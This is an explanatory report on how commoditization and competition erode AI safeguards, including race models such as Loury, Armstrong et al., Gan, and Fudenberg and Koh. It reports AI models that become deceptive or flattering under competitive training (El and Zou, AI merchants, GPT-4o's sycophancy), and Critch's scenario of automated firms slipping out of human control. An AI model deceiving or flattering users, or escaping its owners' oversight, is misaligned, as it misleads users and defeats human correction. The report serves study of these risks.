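In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), security expert Mark Montgomery predicts that companies will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money at the start. Airbnb took some care by running its models on American servers, which greatly reduces the risk of customer data going to China. Other risks, such as a hidden flaw in a widely used model, would fall partly on people outside the company, so Airbnb has less reason to pay to avoid them.

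### Is the frontier becoming a commodity too?

Training and running the best models has not become cheap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 on each task in one extreme case. Du puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $340 million and that of DeepSeek's V3 at $5.4 million, but the smaller figure excludes the experiments before the final training run, and experiments take most of a developer's computing budget. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Du estimates that OpenAI's share of sales fell from 65 to 34 per cent in three years, but the four largest companies still had 81 per cent of the market.

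Only a few companies can build frontier AI, and American export controls on chips make it harder for Chinese companies to do so. This concentration determines who gets a new ability first, but it has much less influence on how many get it later. An ability that only three companies have in January may be free to download before the end of the year. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a gaming card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

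But the followers depend on the leaders. If they advance largely by copying the leaders' methods and training on their models' outputs, a slowdown at the frontier would probably slow them too, after a delay. No phone maker had that much influence over the others. The effect of a slowdown depends on how well followers can find new methods themselves, which is still unknown because the leaders have never stopped.

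### A smaller prize and more people who can go ahead

Commoditization weakens one cause of racing, because being first is worth less if rivals can offer nearly the same product within months. In Loury's model of a patent race, two firms competing for a $100 million prize each spend $12.3 million. Halving the prize cuts each firm's spending to about $6.1 million and lengthens the average wait for the discovery from 1.4 years to 2. Most corporate work does not need the smartest AI model available, as Axios observes, so the market for the best models may be small.

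Frontier AI companies have not invested as if the rewards of leading were shrinking. By April 2026 American companies were building data centres on a scale that Epoch AI compares to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. They may expect much larger rewards later, from AI that can do most human work. A short lead can also make a company compete harder, because it has to regain the lead every few months. Fast Company Middle East reports that in February 2026 Z.ai released a cheaper model resembling Anthropic's newest Opus within a week of the Opus release, and that others soon compressed Z.ai's model to run without an internet connection.

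Commoditization increases the number of developers who can go ahead when others hold back. Suppose each developer who can build a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of releasing it, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one releases it is 27 per cent with three developers and 88 per cent with twenty, even though no developer has become more reckless. By August 2026 some American developers were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese developers went ahead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

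An open-weight release is also permanent. A closed developer can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw a model, but AISI points out that nobody can do these things once copies are in circulation. The House committees estimate that stripping the safeguards from one advanced Chinese model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Openness also lets customers keep their data private and safety researchers examine the parameters. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

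A leader that holds a model back under these conditions mostly gains time. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at hacking. According to the House committees, an American frontier developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks at a comparable level. Software companies therefore had about five months to find and fix their weaknesses before anyone could download a similar tool.

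## How competition removes safeguards without anyone deciding to

Customers who switch to a cheaper or faster product also switch to whatever safeguards its maker uses. A safeguard can therefore become rare even if no firm drops it. This is *selection*, a change in what is common because some firms or practices survive and others disappear. It can happen even if no manager chooses to cut safety tests to keep up with a rival.

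### Careful firms and hasty firms

Suppose firms with 80 per cent of a market test each product for an extra three months, and the rest do not. The hasty firms reach customers sooner, so their sales grow by 15 per cent a year while the careful firms' sales grow by 10 per cent.

| Year | Careful firms' sales ($m) | Hasty firms' sales ($m) | Careful firms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
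| 10 | 207 | 81 | 72% |
| 20 | 538 | 327 | 62% |
| 30 | 1,396 | 1,324 | 51% |
| 50 | 9,391 | 21,673 | 30% |

The hasty firms overtake the careful ones in the thirty-second year, although no firm has changed its practices. The careful firms' managers may feel they have done well, since their sales have grown more than 17-fold.

Each year the ratio of hasty to careful sales rises by a factor of 1.15/1.10, or about 1.045, so the change takes decades. It would take just over six years if careful firms grew by 100 per cent a year and hasty ones by 150 per cent. Investors can speed it up by moving their money to the faster-growing firms. Careful firms can also speed it up by copying the hasty ones, but they would be choosing to do so. To separate the two causes, a researcher would have to track individual firms and measure how much of the decline came from firms changing their practice and how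 much from careful firms growing more slowly.

### Moloch and what holds it back

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described the general form of this trap in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". The title comes from an Allen Ginsberg poem in which the ancient god Moloch stands for whatever keeps a hated civilisation going. In Alexander's account, people are competing for one thing when somebody finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing another. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, while those who refuse fall behind or disappear. Eventually everyone has about the same relative position as before but has lost what they sacrificed.

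One of Alexander's examples is an island where rats make art. When their population outgrows the food supply, a few rats give up art to spend more time foraging, and slightly more of their young survive. After enough generations no rat makes art, though none of them wanted to abolish it. Alexander puts a clothing manufacturer who pays low wages to avoid bankruptcy in the same category, although the manufacturer does make a decision, even if there are few alternatives.

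Alexander lists four things that keep such traps from ruining everything. *Excess resources* let competitors keep things that don't help them win, as when a dead whale sinks to the sea floor and briefly feeds everything around it. *Physical limits* make some sacrifices useless. For example, even the cruellest slave owner gets less work out of people deprived of food and sleep. *Utility maximisation* means firms win partly by giving customers what they want. *Coordination*, through governments, professional codes or social disapproval, changes competitors' incentives.

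He thinks coordination is the only restraint that will last. New technology can remove physical limits, as when robots that need no sleep replace workers. Firms please customers only as far as customers can tell what they are getting. If coffee growers discover a pesticide that raises yields but slowly makes drinkers ill, the growers who use it will outcompete the others until someone finds out.

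### A process that doesn't depend on who carries it out

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch applied similar reasoning to AI in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A *robust agent-agnostic process* tends to continue no matter which people or machines carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It hardly matters who is in front. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member.

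In Critch's main story, about a "production web", companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and energy begin to trade mostly with one another, faster than people can follow. They sell people cheap goods for years, so courts and regulators struggle to show any harm. When people realise that the companies are working towards something else, they are already too dependent on the companies to shut them down. Machines gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

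In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and the stricter countries give way. Every version ends the same way, which is Critch's main point. Making one company's AI safe, or shutting that company down, would leave the pressure to automate in place, and another company would take the next step.

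Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI do what its owners intend, asked why any company would behave like this if its AI served its shareholders. Such a company would also be fully automated and efficient, but it would spend the proceeds on what shareholders want, presumably including a supply of oxygen. Its automated chief executive could also warn the board. Critch replied that boards would give up regular check-ins because these slowed the company down, while each wished the other boards would keep theirs. In Christiano's view, a system that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants is a standard example of a badly aligned AI, so the story does depend on a technical failure.

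They also disagreed about how much keeping human values would slow growth. Christiano thought the effect would be very small. He estimated that an owner who reinvested 95 per cent of income while others reinvested 99 per cent would lose only about half their share of the economy by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. Critch expected small advantages to add up before any government reacted. Another researcher, Carl Shulman, answered that a few governments control most of the world's economic and military power and would step in if honest AI advisers told them they were about to die. Critch still put the chance of human extinction through such a gradual loss of control at 10 per cent or more this century.

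Christiano seems right that the story can end as it does only if the companies' systems fail their owners. But competition could explain why owners would rely on these systems before they worked properly, and Shulman agreed that competition was the main reason anyone would give them so much freedom. Better technical methods and weaker competitive pressure would each make the story less likely.

### Buyers, insurers and courts

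The blog Nintil replied to Alexander's essay almost example by example, arguing that real markets rarely resemble his traps. It says people deal with each other repeatedly, care at least a little about strangers and, unlike evolution, can anticipate problems. In the coffee story, Nintil argues, an independent laboratory or a sick customer would discover the pesticide and the growers would face lawsuits, though it concedes that suing poor farmers in another country would be hard. It also cites research that found no race to the bottom between countries on pollution but some evidence of one on labour rules.

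In the example of the careful and hasty firms, buyers and courts could reverse the result. If lawsuits and lost customers took away 5 per cent of the hasty firms' sales each year, those firms would grow by about 9 per cent instead of 15, and the careful firms would gain market share. Insurers could have the same effect before any accident by charging hasty firms high enough premiums.

Rare disasters are harder to deter this way. Suppose each hasty firm has a 1 per cent chance every year of an accident that bankrupts it. Hasty firms as a group would still grow by almost 14 per cent a year and take over the market. Bankruptcy is the worst penalty a market can impose on a firm, but it is too small here because most of the damage falls on other people. Nintil's argument is much more convincing for harms that are frequent, visible and easy to trace to a seller.

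### Training AI to win over an audience

Selection can also work on the messages a firm sends to customers, and much faster than on firms. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to compete for simulated audiences. The models were told to stick to the facts and wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. An audience of 20 simulated people, all played by an OpenAI model, compared two messages at a time and gave their reasons. The researchers then trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

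The table compares the models trained with text feedback with the same models before training. Another OpenAI model checked the messages for false claims.

| Contest | Model | Contests won after training | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
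| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Many of the false claims were small. A pitch for a watch case described it as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material, and a post about a bombing gave 80 deaths where the article had reported at least 78. The campaign statements also used populist language more often, and the social media posts encouraged risky behaviour more often.

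The trade-off was less consistent than the study's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent rise in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods. It also pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, but those figures come from different models. The 14 per cent rise is about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The best evidence for the argument is Qwen on social media, where the biggest gain came with almost three times as many false posts. Llama's posts, however, became both more popular and more accurate.

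El and Zou tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The training therefore made the pitches more persuasive to people too, but this doesn't show that lies were the reason. Simulated shoppers never receive the product, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and education instead of by personal biographies, misleading pitches and populism still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average. They also compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so some of the change may come from the extra training itself, whatever the audience preferred. This might explain why Qwen made more false claims in its sales pitches even though its sales hardly rose.

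Later experiments have partly confirmed the result. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that bargaining agents became more deceptive when trained to maximise their own gains, although the training did not directly reward deception. But in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a short run of reinforcement learning towards business goals raised deception by only two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Lying more does not always help agents win. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), one group of bidding agents won 80 per cent of the time when their instructions did not mention deception and 66 per cent when the instructions allowed it. Competition might therefore favour moderate deception over constant lying.

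Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tried to make honesty pay in a simulated online marketplace. AI merchants told to be honest still invented product features in 63 to 80 per cent of listings when they had to compete. The researchers then had the marketplace lower a merchant's star rating according to customer complaints, using the penalty

P = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

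Here D is the complaint rate, r is the merchant's current rating from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The term τ is the rate of mistaken complaints that even an honest merchant receives, so honest merchants face no penalty. Customers are less suspicious of highly rated merchants and complain less about their lies, so the factor 1 + λr compensates with a harsher penalty. At the researchers' value of λ, about 3.6, the penalty for a complaint is 4.6 times as large for a top-rated merchant as for a bottom-rated one.

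The penalty protected buyers by moving sales away from merchants who lied. The merchants became much more honest only when they also received a note, after their ratings fell, telling them to reconsider their conduct. Those whose ratings were safe kept making up features. The penalty didn't require checking which claims were true, but it did require buyers who could eventually tell that a seller had misled them.

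### Flattery in ChatGPT

People are less likely to complain about an AI model that agrees with them too much. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. Together with other changes, these ratings seem to have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI then tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

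This resembles El and Zou's experiment, with real users in place of simulated ones. Managers approved the release, however, so it is not a pure example of selection. Accounts differ on how much they knew. OpenAI says its testers had not explicitly flagged flattery. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic, and that managers gave more weight to how often users came back. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases do not show how often the chatbot caused such a crisis.

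Other companies' models flatter people too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility for a quarrel and repair it. Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more likely to return to it (Stanford University, 2026). A company that trains on approval, or judges its models by how often users return, would therefore tend to keep the flattery, even if nobody there wanted to harm customers' relationships.

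Companies also face some pressure to keep safeguards. OpenAI withdrew the update after public ridicule, and by late 2025 it faced five wrongful-death lawsuits and was trying to balance safety against engagement, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025). But it restored a warmer tone because users missed the old one. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over what he called "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", The Decoder reports.

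Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 102 models from 17 companies and found that newer models did not tend to flatter more than older ones. This is evidence against the idea that competition steadily favours flattery. In their experiment with 1,500 people, users found an ordinary chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it was made more flattering. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results if people like flattery only up to a point, and existing models may already be close to that point. However, Conlon and Schwardmann studied decisions such as how to invest money or share it with a stranger, and they compared the 102 models only on their first replies. Competition could favour flattery more in long conversations with lonely or distressed people, where the worst reported harm occurred.

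## What models and experiments say about rivals, their number and safety

In Loury's model of a patent race, the only harm from haste is wasted money. Later models of AI races add the possibility that a hurried developer causes a disaster. Researchers have also watched people and language models play simple races of this kind. Most of these studies found that rivalry makes development faster and less safe. The findings are much less consistent on whether greater danger slows a race, whether rivals should know more about each other, and whether one cautious firm makes others cautious. The answers often depend on assumptions that are easy to miss.

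### Two teams and the gap between them

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care which team succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

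Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It compares two payoffs:

- winning this way is worth s − Δ
- letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e)

The second team gives up if winning is worth no more to it than losing, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, the highest that keeps it in front. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a payoff of 0.2, the same as it gets from losing. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, and its payoff would be almost 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it gets from losing.

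Two equally capable teams take no precautions at all. Halving the enmity helps the leader as much as doubling its lead.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, when enmity is 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
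| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger. If capabilities are public, adding teams narrows the average gap between the best two. If teams don't know any capabilities, even their own, each of five teams has a smaller chance of winning than each of two, so it risks less by cutting its precautions. Extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

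Ignorance is safest because no team knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. In the table, publishing every team's capability is safer than letting each team know only its own, but this advantage disappears at maximum enmity. Each team chooses only once, so no team can make a promise, notice a breach or respond to it.

### Three labs that share a danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each of three labs decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches each dangerous stage. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.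 Otherwise, they compete for a prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes early.

A lab in this race accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the accumulated hazard of catastrophe by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much an earlier finish improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, which gives 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. Under a common rule that served the labs' joint interest, a month's delay would be worthwhile for a reduction in danger of only 0.25 per cent. This threshold is lower because the rule would take all the danger into account, while a single lab considers only a third of what it adds, and because slowing every lab equally would leave their chances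 of winning the prize unchanged.

| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, if speed did not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs, if each counted all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
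| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so even labs that spend less than a thousandth of their computing on capability research finish within six years.

A shared rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If the contest for the prize is removed first, that accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 per cent. If the labs first take into account all the danger they add, that accounts for 42 points, and removing the contest accounts for the remaining 27, or 39 per cent. Neither order is more correct, and the contest's average share is about 65 per cent. The two causes multiply each other, so it makes little sense to argue about which is to blame. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 or 20 per cent of the reduction, depending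 on the order, and 44 per cent on average.

The 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the three companies are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing on capability research, then set κ so that they would choose to do so. The prize share, the discount rate and the growth of computing are assumptions too. The result of 69 months depends on all of these.

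No value of κ makes the labs choose 50 per cent if the period is shorter than about 13 months, or if the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, although those estimates do not assume development at full speed. The benefit of delay also depends on steady progress in safety research. If that research made no progress, slower labs would spend longer in danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

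Labs offset part of the benefit of extra safety work by going faster. When all labs have to spend 25 per cent of their computing on safety, they raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety checks but not speed, will not slow the race.

### Why more rivals usually mean more danger

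In Gan's model, each lab hurries more as the number of labs grows, because it takes into account a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. This version assumes that an extra lab adds no danger unless the labs speed up. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the pressure on each one peaks at three labs, but total danger keeps rising up to five labs, the largest number Gan tried.

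*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result in a different way. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed and a smaller fraction into safety. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. Dziuda explained in a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win.

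Bueno de Mesquita adds that this may explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in the technology. They would be in the position of the hockey players who voted for helmets. The explanation is plausible, but a leading firm might also want rules because they would burden smaller rivals, and the model gives no way to distinguish between these motives.

These results don't show that fewer firms would be better overall. Gan leaves out what customers gain from cheaper or earlier AI, and in Loury's model that kind of gain could make even an excessive race worth having. A merger would probably be worth almost any rise in prices if it lowered the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent, but it would be harder to judge if it lowered the risk from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent.

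### When two firms can pause without a government

Firms that can observe and respond to each other have more options than the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that care only about profit and can change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any moment, but only if at least one firm is ahead of safety research. A firm's profit grows at rate α when it develops at top speed, and shrinks at rate β when its rival does.

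Suppose α is 40 per cent a year, β is 30 per cent and g is one half. The firms can race at top speed or *pace* themselves, which means keeping level with safety research. Suppose also that the danger is the same however far they get ahead of that research. The outcome then depends on two comparisons.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g) × (α − β), or 5 per cent a year. If the danger is below 5 per cent a year, both firms are better off racing, and no threat or promise between them can sustain a permanent joint slowdown.

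If one firm slows to the pace of safety research while its rival races on, it gives up (1 − g) × α, or 20 per cent a year, in growth. If the danger exceeds that loss, a firm in the lead gains by holding back for a while, even against a rival that never does. Of endless racing and pacing, only pacing is then stable.

Between 5 and 20 per cent, both racing and pacing are stable, because neither firm gains by changing course alone. Both prefer pacing, so they are in a stag hunt. They can sustain pacing if each will respond to the other's racing by racing forever. Faster safety research, more patient firms and a small difference between α and β all make pacing easier to sustain. When that difference is small, most of each firm's growth comes at its rival's expense, so the firms together gain little by racing.

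The leader's choice also depends on how far AI is already ahead of safety research. If the gap is large, safety research would take so long to catch up that the leader prefers to keep going. This is a problem for anyone who plans to pause later, when the danger is obvious.

Greater danger slows these firms down, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a two-player race in which it does not slow the players. Both suffer the same catastrophe whichever of them deploys first, so the danger does not affect a player's choice between deploying now and waiting. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that holds back can postpone the danger. The two models therefore differ in whether a firm's delay makes a disaster less likely or only changes whose system causes it. A leader several years ahead is closer to the first case, and a leader one month ahead is closer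 to the second. The lead of the best closed models over open-weight ones is probably between these two.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) changed two of these assumptions. In their model, a firm that stops can never restart, and danger comes only from pushing the technology further, not from using what already exists. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both always stop eventually. They go at least as far as a monopolist would. At most, they go as far as a firm that always wrongly believes its rival is about to stop, and so expects to pull ahead by continuing a little longer. This upper limit also holds for more than two firms if every firm sees every other firm stop.

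### What rivals should know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams are safest when they know nothing, whereas in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a firm could break an agreement and build a lead before its rival noticed. In the numerical example above, with a discount rate of 15 per cent and a danger of 10 per cent a year, pacing can survive if firms are able to hide their progress for at most 3.3 years. With a danger of 6 per cent, the limit is about eight months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the time that progress stays hidden.

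The models give different results because firms can use information about rivals differently in each. A team that chooses its safety level once can respond to news of a close rival only by taking more risk, while a firm that chooses repeatedly can also use such information to check that the rival is keeping its promises. AI companies make these decisions repeatedly, so the second kind of model is a better guide to them, at least until one company believes it is near the end of the race.

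Faster news can still do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops first falls behind and remains in danger until its rival notices and stops too. If news travels slowly enough, neither firm wants to stop first, so both can race forever. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other might never stop, whatever happens. Quick news makes stopping first safer, but it also means a firm loses less by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped.

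In one of their examples, if the rates are yearly, each year of racing carries a 63 per cent chance of disaster. Suppose each firm sees about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years on average to reach its rival, the two can agree to stop at once. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so both race until disaster. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, although the exact limits depend heavily on the numbers in the example.

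Firms could also share the discoveries themselves. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings on capabilities immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule even without that rule. Each lab's research would speed up all of them equally, so no lab could get ahead, and each would take into account all the danger its research added. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, equal teams take no precautions, because a team can still win by being reckless. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Publication also helps newcomers, which Gan's model does not include.

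### One firm that slows down first

According to the Harris School of Public Policy, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that if one company can credibly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too. Gan is less hopeful. If one of three labs reduces its capability research to the level set by the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement from binding all three labs to the rule.

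When one lab slows down, its rivals may speed up because they become more likely to win. If the prize is nearly all they care about, better odds leave them with less to gain by hurrying. But if they also have a valuable business that they keep whether they win or lose, better odds can make the prize more worth chasing. Gan shows that when N labs start level and one slows slightly, the others slow only if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times what each lab keeps anyway. With two labs that threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. With three labs the prize must be worth more than three times what each keeps, and with ten labs more than 80 times. A study with only two firms could therefore greatly overstate how well leading by example would work in a crowded industry.

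### Dearer and cheaper computing

All developers need computing power, so a government might try to slow them by making it more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, worked out when this would make them safer. Each developer divides its computing between performance, p, and safety, s, according to

p = B × (computing for performance)^b

s = A × (computing for safety)^a × p^(−θ)

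Here s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, and A and B are constants. The exponents a and b set how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a developer buys four times as much computing and divides it in the same proportions as before, s is multiplied by 4^(a − θb). If a and b are both 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by 41 per cent when θ is 0.5 and fall by 29 per cent when θ is 1.5.

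When developers are alike, more expensive computing makes them safer only if θ is greater than a/b. If θ is smaller, a higher price makes them cut safety by more than the fall in performance justifies. The value of θ may differ between products, and it could be low for self-driving cars because people won't buy a fast car that crashes. For frontier AI, there is little evidence about how safety improves with computing, so it is uncertain whether a higher price would make developers more or less safe.

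Jensen and colleagues modeled a race between two developers, with no others able to enter and neither able to leave. In their model, making computing cheap enough for one developer brings the risk of disaster as close to zero as desired, because that developer can win easily and spend its remaining resources on safety. A small subsidy can instead raise the risk. So can a subsidy to a developer that is only slightly more cautious than its rival, even though the more cautious developer seems the obvious one to help.

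Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that more resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but lower the risk when there are few firms and raise it when the number of firms exceeds the critical number. The Harris School summary suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, and adding a publicly funded project that puts safety first. A limit on computing alone could raise the risk if it applied to only two or three developers.

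### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race online in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The points for each round went to the player in the row:

| | Opponent plays safe | Opponent plays unsafe |
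|---|---|---|
| **Player plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds. The player who was further ahead won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, multiplied by the share of rounds the winner had played unsafe.

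The main analysis covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their willingness to gamble in a separate test did not predict how they played.

The rules may explain why the higher risk made no difference. Against an opponent who always plays safe, one unsafe round out of nine is enough to win the whole prize, and even in the most dangerous version it brings only a 10 per cent risk of losing the prize. If both players are unsafe in every round of that version, each can expect only about 7 points, compared with 59 if both play safe. When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, however, the game is hardly a dilemma, because each can expect about 61 points if both are always unsafe, slightly more than if both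 play safe.

In analyses that were not planned in advance, people tended to copy their opponents. Among players who were level and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. People who started by playing unsafe also tended to keep doing so.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, those further behind seemed less likely to play unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that each choice depends on everything that came before it, so the figures do not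 prove that one move caused the next.

Two features of the design limit what the experiment can show about competition. Every participant had a rival, so there is no comparison group without one. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas in Gan's model much of the trouble comes from danger that a lab imposes on others.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did so 22 and 33 per cent of the time, respectively. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent, while people averaged 56 per cent.

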